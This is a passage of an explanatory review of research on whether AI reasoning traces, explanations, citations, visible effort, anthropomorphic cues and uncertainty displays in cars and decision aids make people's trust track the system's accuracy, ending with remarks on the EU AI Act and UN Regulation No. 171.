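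Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. Participants also saw how the changed target would begin. They picked the correct earlier sentence 29.0% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. A background in science or engineering, familiarity with reasoning traces, and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only 40% of the time.

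The average combines very different results for the models. People were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 figure is about five standard errors below chance, counting only the variation between participants, so random guessing would not explain it. People seem to have had a consistent idea of how the trace worked, and on Qwen-3's traces it led them away from the right sentence.

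One of the test's own examples suggests what that idea might be. James runs three sprints, three times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres. How far does he run in a week? The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates, in order, are:

- A, a remark that James is doing sprints
- B, a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
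- D, "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because the target repeats a fact from it. When the researchers deleted C, the model no longer stated the length of a sprint at that point and instead wrote a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find".

Deleting B made no difference because the model could still read the length of a sprint in the problem. Any test that removes one sentence at a time has this weakness. If a fact appears twice, deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so the test counts neither as an influence, even though the model needs at least one of them.

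C influenced the target in a different sense. It seems to have led the model to go through the facts one by one before calculating. Without C, the model moved on sooner and might well have used the 60 metres a sentence later. A reader who asks for the reason behind "Each sprint is 60 meters" usually wants to know what makes it true, and the answer is the problem statement. Levy and colleagues asked what made the model write that sentence at that moment. Both are fair questions, but a reader can get the second one wrong and still understand well why the sentence is true.

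People did well where the two coincide. In a problem about dance classes, most participants correctly chose "Let me calculate 25% of 16" as the sentence that led to "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Yet even there, deleting the chosen sentence only made the model begin to multiply by 0.25 instead of dividing by four. As far as the example shows, the model's conclusion did not change.

The method may also exaggerate small influences. The researchers had the model always choose its most probable next word. This rules out random variation, but when two words are nearly tied, a small shift in probability can change the whole sentence. If the model gives "Each" a probability of 51% and "So" 49%, a deletion that shifts two points from "Each" to "So" produces a different sentence. Herrewijnen and colleagues object more generally to tests that remove text, because the result can be unnatural and models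 may respond to that. Levy and colleagues limited the problem by counting only changes that clearly altered the meaning. The test questions were also easy enough for the models to solve every time, and METR would expect a trace to be least informative on easy questions.

The test shows that people are poor at predicting what a model would have written if its trace had been different. That matters for a developer who wants to repair a model, or for a user who reads "Hmm, let me break this down" as filler. The test does not show that people misunderstand the argument in a trace. Anyone who reads that James runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres can check the calculation, whatever made the model write it.

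Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that when people saw each explanation on its own, they rated unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as faithful ones. A chat agent normally gives its users one response at a time, with nothing to compare it with.

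## Why would a display persuade if it carries no information about accuracy?

A display probably persuades because people judge a machine by signs that often accompany good work, such as a stated reason, a long argument or visible effort. In experiments that held output quality constant, several of these signs raised trust or a closely related rating. But most of the evidence comes from studies involving photocopiers, diet apps, travel websites and simulated cars. Only length has been tested directly in an AI's visible reasoning, where it made little difference.

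### Reasons that explain nothing

People may respond to the form of a reason without taking in its content. The classic evidence is an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

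| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For small favours, a reason that gave no information worked as well as a real one. Langer and colleagues think people were following a script of agreeing to a favour when it comes with a reason. For big favours, the empty reason had no effect, which they attribute to people thinking harder when agreeing is more of a burden.

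These percentages come from very few people. Fourteen of 15 people agreed to a small favour when given an empty reason, compared with nine of 15 given no reason. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the standard error of that difference at 14 percentage points. Across all favours, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, and this 12.5-point difference is barely larger than its standard error of 11 points. One of the two experimenters also knew what result the researchers expected.

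*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) partially repeated the photocopier study and failed to reproduce its result. People agreed to the request less often after "because I don't want to wait" than after "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the reason. Two further studies in the same article did not reproduce the original result either. Langer and colleagues replied that "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than popular accounts usually draw from the photocopier study.

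*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight people agreed that the empty explanations had made the algorithm more understandable. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

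Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. An exact test of two out of ten against nine out of ten gives p = .005, so the difference in answers to that question is unlikely to be due to chance. It's less clear that the explanations were empty. The one for meals said that the recommended dish would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the claim about the result has content, and the people without explanations never read it. All four who chose the salad after empty explanations said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so the claim itself may have persuaded them.

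Merely showing an explanation is not always enough to persuade people. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier and then estimate its accuracy. They guessed significantly too low when its explanations made little sense to a human reader. This is still worrying because their estimates depended on how sensible the explanations looked and not just on how often they had seen the classifier get things right.

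The closest test for visible reasoning is the "thinking" panel described earlier. It contained no reasoning but still raised a combined score for understanding and trust. A stricter test would show some people the real trace and others an equally fluent trace from a different question.

### Longer explanations

The best evidence that length persuades comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which users normally don't see, and the researchers call the probability of the chosen answer the model's confidence. They showed people questions with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

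The calibration gap is how much further people's estimates are from the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence is. Suppose people give 60 answers an 80% chance of being right, but only 60% are right. They give another 40 answers a 50% chance, and half are right. Their estimates are off by 20 points for the first set and exact for the second, an average error of 12 points across all 100 answers. If the model's own confidence is off by 4 points on average, the calibration gap is 8 points.

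The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's score and people's score at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Discrimination score | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
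| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If confidence follows bell curves of equal spread, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for people. The models' hidden probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but readers got little of that information from the explanations.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50–63% right. Someone used to a more accurate chat agent would therefore guess too high. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why people were so much worse than the models at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on the same set.

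In a second experiment, 179 people read answers of three lengths. The shortest, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The middle version added a brief reason, and the longest had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but they got no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (discrimination was 0.57 for the shortest version and 0.54 for the longest).

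The longer versions also gave more reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of reasons. A reader may sensibly assume that an answer with more reasons behind it is more likely to be right. That assumption fails when a model can produce as many reasons for a wrong answer as for a right one. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training adds to the problem, because developers train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to choose longer ones.

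This seems to conflict with the hiring experiment, where brief and extensive reasoning had similar effects. One possible explanation is that each of Steyvers's participants saw all three lengths, on different questions, and could compare them, whereas each participant in the hiring experiment saw only one. Another is that Steyvers's shortest answers gave no reason. The evidence for an effect was also stronger for the step from no reason to a brief one than for the step from brief to long. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, was above 100 for the first step and 25 for the second. The presence of reasoning may therefore matter more than its length.

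The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded by starting answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's real confidence was. As in the fact-checking study described earlier, stated certainty strongly affected what people believed. To simulate a system whose wording matches its confidence, the researchers then set two confidence cut-offs and kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit: "not sure" below the lower cut-off, "sure" above the upper one, and "somewhat sure" in between. In these ratings, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were narrower than with the models' ordinary explanations.

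Matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions, because they knew too little about the subjects. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's rejected answers were right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up. The simulation also can't show how people would behave with a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. They might learn to rely more on "I am sure", which would be reasonable only while the model's confidence stayed accurate.

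### Visible effort and waiting

A reasoning trace that appears word by word also looks like work. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton tested whether visible work makes a service seem better. They built a mock travel website where 266 people ran the same flight search and got identical results. Some got them at once, and others waited 10 to 60 seconds while watching either a plain progress bar or a running display of the airline sites "being searched" and the fares "found". People who saw the running display rated the service 5.36 out of 7 for value, and those who saw only the bar rated it 4.96.

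In a second experiment, each of 118 people used two sites, one instant and one slow. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it to the instant one after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% preferred it.

Buell and Norton think the display raised ratings by making people grateful to the company. A third experiment counts against the explanation that it simply informed people how much the site was doing. Some people read a list of about 100 sites that the service was going to search, then waited 30 seconds in front of a bar. On average, they believed it had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the running display guessed 28. Yet those who watched the display rated the service higher (5.13 against 4.49), felt that the website had made more effort for them, and were more grateful to the company.

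Visible effort can make people judge a bad result more harshly. On a mock dating site, a 15-second wait with visible work lowered the site's rating from 3.24 to 2.47 when the "perfect match" had an unattractive photograph. With an attractive photograph, the same wait raised the rating from 3.34 to 4.06, though that difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). People can judge a photograph in a second, but users of a chat agent often can't tell that an answer is poor, so visible effort might still improve the agent's reputation when its answers are poor.

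Buell and Norton's measure of value covered quality, willingness to use the site, willingness to pay and whether others would approve. People can value a service more without believing that it makes fewer mistakes.

A chat agent's delay can suggest effort even when the screen shows no work. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with help from GPT-4o. The software delayed the start of each reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed. People who waited 2 seconds found the replies less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20, though the same model wrote them all. Many participants thought the delay meant the model was deliberating, but some who waited 20 seconds became frustrated or began to doubt the system. The delay did not clearly change how participants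 used the chatbot.

This adds to the earlier doubt about the "thinking" panel, because the pause that came with it could have produced part of the higher score. Cox and colleagues mention work in which a brain icon and phrases such as "I believe that the user stated" made a chatbot seem to perform closer to people's expectations. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing the words "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust and made the system seem more transparent. A system could display those words whether or not it was analyzing anything.

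In livelier exchanges, people want quick replies. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the fastest virtual character they had talked to and rejected the slowest. A pause that seems thoughtful before advice may seem like a fault mid-conversation.

Users can reasonably read a wait as a sign of care, because many chat agents offer a slower mode that reasons for longer and is often more accurate. But a company can also add a delay that doesn't improve the answer, as the researchers did here, and users can't tell which kind of delay they are seeing.

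### A car with a name and a voice

Visible reasoning often sounds like a person thinking aloud ("Hmm, let me break this down"), which may make a system seem to have a mind. In the best-known experiment on this effect, reported in *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove themselves, a second used a car that could steer and control its speed, and a third used the same automated car, now named Iris and given a woman's recorded voice. The voice gave roughly the same information that an experimenter gave the second group. On the second course, another vehicle hit the car in an almost unavoidable crash.

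| Average | Own driving | Automated car | Automated car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed to have a humanlike mind (0–10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust on the questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calm during the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the vehicle | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The last three rows are standardised, so zero is roughly the average for all participants. The researchers measured calm by heart rate and by how startled people looked on video, and treated it as a sign of trust. On a measure that combined calm with the questionnaire, people trusted Iris significantly more than the nameless car (p = .02).

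On the questionnaire alone, the difference between the two automated cars was not significant (p = .14). The combined result therefore depends heavily on whether calm is a good measure of trust. It may not be, since people in the nameless automated car reported far more trust than those who drove themselves but were no calmer in the crash. A friendly voice may calm people without changing how much they trust the car's driving.

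Waytz and colleagues argue that the name and voice made the car seem more able to think, and so more competent. Their statistical test of this explanation also included the people who drove an ordinary car themselves, so some of the pattern it detected reflects the fact that an automated car really can do more than an ordinary one.

A human appearance doesn't reliably increase trust. The cartoon chauffeur described earlier led to less trust than the miniature animated road, and the sympathetic "thinking" panel led to less trust than the expert one. Neither study separates humanlike wording from the other differences between the displays. Researchers could test the effect of that wording in visible reasoning by showing two groups the same steps, with the "Hmm" and "let me" removed from one version.

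### Links that few people check

A display can also reassure people by making an answer look easy to verify. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers in brackets. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links drawn at random from other people's questions.

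The researchers started from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, the chance to check an answer can raise trust even if nobody takes it. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. This fits the earlier experiment in which most people never clicked on a source, and the finding that people check less when checking takes effort.

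People counted as checking a citation if they rested the mouse on the citation number long enough to see the web address. The article doesn't report what happened when people opened a page and read it. Answers whose citations people checked earned lower trust, either because doubtful people were more likely to check or because the address gave them a reason to doubt. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. When people checked random citations, their trust in the answers averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73, p = .38).

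According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence in the main text is less direct. The main text reports that random citations produced significantly less trust than relevant ones, and it compares random citations with no citations only for the answers that people checked. The comparison between zero, one and five citations also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so its result looks more certain than it is.

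Checking may explain the lower trust in random citations, since a random "[1]" looks exactly like a relevant one until someone checks it. Of the people who saw citations, 42% checked at least one. Someone who asks about the Moon and finds a link to a page about sales software may well distrust the next few answers too, without checking those. If so, even occasional checking gives some protection against irrelevant links, at least for people who get several answers from the same system.

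ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers then ran the answer through a web search and attached the top results. Even the relevant links therefore did not show where the answers came from, and in that respect they were like a post-hoc explanation. The search also caused a short delay, which the answers without citations did not have.

Like citations, visible reasoning may reassure readers because they know they could check each step, even if they check none. This is only an inference from how people respond to citations. Researchers could test it by having some steps refer to documents that readers can open and others to documents they can't, then comparing trust among readers who never try to open any.

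## Which displays make trust follow accuracy?

Displays that change when the machine becomes less reliable come closest to making trust follow accuracy, and the best evidence for them comes from driving simulators. In one experiment, drivers who had a display of the car's uncertainty trusted the car less in thick fog than in clear weather, while drivers without the display trusted it about equally in both. Drivers with the display also kept a larger safety margin when the car failed. Displays in decision aids have worked less well. Confidence scores made trust follow accuracy more closely but didn't improve decisions, and warnings mostly made people accept less advice, both good and bad.

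A remedy works if people get better at telling when the machine is right, so lower trust is a poor measure of success. The improvement appears as a higher d′ or, in studies that didn't count acceptances, as a wider gap between trust in good conditions and trust in bad ones.

### Seven bars and a confused face

Two simulator experiments from 2013 seem to contradict each other. Helldin and colleagues put seven bars on the instrument panel. *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020) describes how more bars filled as the system's confidence rose, like the signal strength on a phone. Drivers who saw the bars trusted the automation less than drivers who did not. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a confused face with open palms, which appeared when the automation reached its limits. Drivers with this symbol trusted the automation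 more and were more aware of the situation.

Both displays seem to have made drivers safer. Drivers in Helldin's study took back control faster. When the automation failed, those in Beller's study had a longer time to collision (the seconds left before impact if speeds stay the same).

The bars are always in view, so a driver notices whenever the system is less than fully confident. The face appears only in unclear situations, and a driver may take its absence to mean that all is well. This difference could explain why only the bars lowered trust. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, suggest that the bars lowered trust because they gave no reason for the uncertainty. However, the face did not give a reason either. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Peintner and colleagues in which bars and percentages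 again lowered trust.

The two averages can differ even if both displays calibrate trust equally well. Suppose drivers without a display always rate their trust in a car at 7 out of 10. With a display, they rate it at 8 when the car's confidence is high and 3 when its confidence is low. The same display would raise these drivers' average trust to 7.5 if the car's confidence were high for 90% of the drive, but lower it to 5.5 if confidence were high for only half.

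The drivers in Beller's study used both a more reliable and a less reliable automation, so the worsening test from the first section is possible, but we can't infer its result from a higher average.

Drivers can also trust automation less but rely on it more. Helldin's drivers said they trusted the automation less, yet they could look away from the road for longer. That is sensible if the bars showed them when looking away was safe.

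### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, tested an animated heartbeat display in a simulated self-driving car. Thirty-four people sat in a mock-up Land Rover cockpit while the car drove itself along a British motorway for 20 minutes. Fog varied the visibility between about a kilometre and about 90 metres. Fog can realistically make a car's sensors less reliable because it scatters lidar pulses. On one group's instrument panel, the heartbeat rose from 50 beats a minute in clear weather to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red at each increase. The other group had no such display. Both groups did a visual search task on a tablet.

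During the drive, the experimenter asked people to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely. Trust rose and fell with visibility only among those who saw the heartbeat (p < .001 for the difference between the groups), even though the others could see the fog through the windscreen.

After 40 seconds in the thickest fog, the car came upon a stopped vehicle and prompted the driver to take over with seven seconds left before a collision.

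| Average at the takeover | No display | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |

The first two differences were significant but the third was not, so the drivers with the heartbeat did not clearly react sooner. They were probably more aware of their surroundings because they had already shifted their attention. When the fog closed in, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, while the other group's gaze hardly changed.

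The trust ratings alone would be weak evidence. The researchers had explained what the heartbeat meant, so participants asked to rate their trust as a percentage may simply have repeated what the display showed. This is less of a problem for the measurements of where they looked and how they steered.

A harder test would include a display that is sometimes wrong. The heartbeat matched the fog perfectly, and the car's only failure came when the heartbeat was fastest. If the car failed while the heartbeat was calm, drivers who had learned to look up only when it sped up could be worse off than drivers with no display. Some pedestrians in Leeds similarly walked in front of a car because its light had always been right.

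The heartbeat display also had drawbacks. People found the drive more effortful and solved fewer search tasks, even when the display showed the lowest uncertainty. Shortly before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their time looking at it. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep watching it for long in a car that seldom fails, and they cite a study by Large and colleagues in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it.

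Displays can also use touch. Krüger and colleagues report that Kunze's group later combined a display at the edge of the driver's vision with a vibrating seat. This reduced workload compared with a display that drivers had to look at directly, and it improved takeovers. Krüger's own design is a belt that vibrates on the side from which another vehicle is approaching. When the sensors can't determine which lane that vehicle is in, the vibration moves back and forth across the possible directions. Unlike a heartbeat display, this shows the driver what is uncertain. The fourteen people who tried the belt in a simulator understood the signal and used it when they needed it.

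### Uncertain paths and repeated rides

Experiments in which people only watch a filmed ride can't test whether they take over more safely, so they depend on questionnaires. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two online studies of this kind. In the first, 280 people each watched one simulated ride of about two minutes. Most saw the expected paths of their own car and of other vehicles, in one of 12 styles. In some styles the path turned from blue to red, or faded out, as the prediction became less certain. Trust did not differ significantly between any style and a ride without paths.

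The colours in that study did not single out predictions that were likely to fail, because the simulated predictions were always right and every path was blue near the vehicle and red at its far end. According to the article's abstract, colour conveys uncertainty best, but the study found no clearly best method, and the researchers chose colour partly because of earlier work.

The second study used camera, radar and lidar recordings of a real drive and ran current prediction and planning software on the data. Another 238 people watched the resulting film, which lasted nearly seven minutes and had four versions. Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 among those who saw the car's planned path and 3.41 among those who did not (p = .004), although a test across all four versions was not significant (p = .09). In the same research group's 2022 experiment, showing the planned path had lowered trust by 0.43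 points.

Showing the predicted paths of other vehicles raised viewers' ratings of the car's steering from 5.51 to 5.93 out of 7, and of its braking and acceleration from 5.24 to 5.67. One of the researchers had driven the car by hand during the recording, so the display led viewers to give the software more credit for driving that a person had done.

Colley and colleagues consider such displays suitable for calibrating passengers' expectations, but acknowledge that testing this would require comparing cars with different capabilities. They cite work by Kraus and colleagues in which high transparency prevented trust from falling after a malfunction. This is a good result if people had already allowed for that kind of malfunction, but if the explanation merely reassured them, their trust became less responsive to reliability.

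Trust can also rise when people repeatedly watch a display that shows the software's mistakes. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people in the United States watch six eight-minute films of real commutes through Ulm, one each morning and evening for three days. The films showed the same kind of detection and pedestrian-intention graphics as the 2022 experiment. Trust averaged 3.43 out of 5 on the first day, 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose too, from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3.

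The same networks processed all six films, so the software did not improve between the first day and the third. People may reasonably have trusted the car more because it completed every ride without an accident, or they may just have got used to the flicker. Every ride included the graphics, so we cannot tell whether trust would have risen as much without them.

Trust may not have followed the software's errors closely. Viewers complained that the software did worse in low light, and one wrote that "a lot of lights got recognized as signs". Yet they trusted the car slightly more in the evening than in the morning (3.73 against 3.69, p = .03), and also rated its recognition of vehicles higher. The evening film always came second, though, so having already seen the morning film may explain the difference.

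Some viewers did use the graphics to check the software. Ten of the 25 who left comments mentioned mistakes, such as a statue marked as a person, and Jansen and colleagues report that these viewers' trust eroded. They also cite a finding by Woide and colleagues that a map of detected vehicles builds trust only if passengers can compare it with the road, and that showing vehicles that don't exist undermines trust. People can use this kind of display to catch mistakes if they also look at the road.

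### Confidence scores that change trust without changing results

Decision aids can show their uncertainty as a number. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether Americans in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. They earned five cents for each correct prediction, lost two for each wrong one, and learned after each case whether they had been right. Some saw a message showing how often the AI was correct on similar people, for example, "8 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that these figures matched the AI's real success rates.

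People who saw the figures trusted the AI more when it was confident and less when it was not. This held even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. But their final predictions were no more accurate.

This is partly because knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only when a better source is available. In a two-way choice, the AI always picks the outcome it considers more likely, so its confidence never falls below 50%. If it is 60% confident, someone who picks the opposite will be right only 40% of the time, unless she knows something that the AI doesn't. If she decides for herself and is also right 60% of the time on such cases, she does no better than if she had accepted the AI's predictions.

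Some participants did have a fact that the AI lacked, because the researchers had trained one version without data on marital status. That version was still right 83% of the time, compared with 84% for the full one, so knowing marital status can't have helped much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people need knowledge that covers the AI's particular mistakes. For similar reasons, wording matched to a language model's confidence did not help people with multiple-choice questions on subjects they knew little about.

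In a second experiment, the researchers found that explanations had no perceivable effect on trust calibration. The explanations listed feature weights, which could in theory warn people of a doubtful case because no single feature would stand out.

A single accuracy figure for the whole system is even less useful for making trust follow accuracy, because it is the same for every answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the study of fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier, showing the AI's overall accuracy made people accept more of its verdicts, both right and wrong.

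### Making people think first

Some remedies keep the display the same but change when people see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are obstacles that make people think analytically, such as requiring them to decide before the advice appears. These significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the advice.

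People performed better with such designs but trusted and liked them less. A company that chooses its interface by customer ratings may therefore pick the one that leads to the worst decisions. The benefit was greatest for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy mental effort, and they are probably not the users who most need protection.

### A warning on every answer

Warnings are easier to add, and many chat agents already print one under the text box. But a warning can reduce overreliance by making people accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong. In the invented example below, an agent answers 200 yes-or-no questions, 150 of them correctly. People accept each answer or choose the opposite.

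| | Right answers accepted (of 150) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Good decisions (of 200) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 120 | 30 | 140 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Same warning on every answer | 93 | 19 | 124 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Warning that tracks doubtful answers | 120 | 19 | 151 | 1.15 | −0.27 |

The general warning cuts the wrong acceptance rate from 60% to 38%, but it also cuts the right acceptance rate from 80% to 62%. People avoid 11 mistakes but turn down 27 more good answers. Their d′ barely changes, so they are hardly better at telling the two apart. The third row has the same wrong acceptance rate, but there the rate falls because people distinguish right answers from wrong ones better.

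In this example, a general warning is still worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than about two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one (27 ÷ 11). That may be true of advice about drug doses, but probably not of restaurant recommendations.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found roughly the pattern in the second row with real warnings. They asked 400 people to answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate the contents of two photographed jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, then answered again. One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a disclaimer urging them to verify it, and a third saw highlights on words the model was uncertain about. The fourth received guidance that did not state the answer directly.

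The researchers looked at what people did when the advice contradicted their first answer. The right response then depends on which of the two is better, so even inaccurate advice about the jars can be worth following. If someone guesses 250 chickpeas and the model suggests 330, the model's figure is far from the true count, but moving towards it still helps.

All three remedies reduced overreliance, but mostly by reducing reliance in general. Only the disclaimer made reliance more appropriate overall, and only on the LSAT questions. The disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. It can prompt people to check, though, and checking an argument against a passage is easier than counting beans hidden inside a jar. There were only two LSAT questions, so the result may also depend on those particular texts.

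Of the three, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked the advice less with it, although it might seem the most promising because it varies from answer to answer. Bo and colleagues note that the highlights reflect the model's uncertainty about each word, not about meaning. A model might give "therefore" and "so" similar probabilities in a sound argument, yet give every word in a false one a high probability. A car's heartbeat display would have the same fault if it followed the engine speed instead of the fog.

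The guidance without an answer helped people stick to their own judgment when they were right, but took significantly longer to read. In some conditions, people's confidence also rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

Everyone in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a way of making people think first. The researchers chose this procedure because showing the advice immediately can inflate overreliance. The remedies might therefore help ordinary users more than these participants, because ordinary users often ask a chat agent before trying to answer.

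### Remedies for visible reasoning

The more promising remedies for visible reasoning described earlier show readers cues that can look different when the answer is wrong. These cues include links to sources, two-sided explanations and colours that tie each step to the facts of the problem.

Letting people edit an agent's plan did not calibrate their trust any better. People can correct a step only if they see that it is wrong. A checklist of what a correct answer requires may help them spot errors, but it could also make them more confident in the errors they miss.

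Kunze's drivers had two advantages over most readers of a reasoning trace. The signal they saw varied with a real cause of failure, and they could look at the road when it rose. A reader who sees that a step is doubtful also needs a way to check it, such as a document that settles the point. Otherwise, like Zhang's participants, she knows when to doubt the AI but has no better answer.

### What the rules require

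Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. It must also let them remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

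Awareness is easier to achieve than calibrated trust. A provider might try to achieve it with training or a standing notice, but a notice can make people more cautious about good and bad outputs alike. Article 14 does not limit how often people may accept wrong outputs, or require an experiment comparing people's decisions with and without the display. Most everyday uses of a chat agent also fall outside the high-risk category.

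UN Regulation No. 171 covers cars that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to show the driver the status of the assistance, monitor whether the driver is engaged, and issue escalating warnings if she isn't. These rules target inattention, which is only one result of overtrust. A driver can keep her eyes on the road and still brake too late because she expects the car to brake for her.

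Neither rule requires evidence that trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Regulation No. 171 also does not apply to robotaxis, whose passengers can watch a screen but are not responsible for driving.
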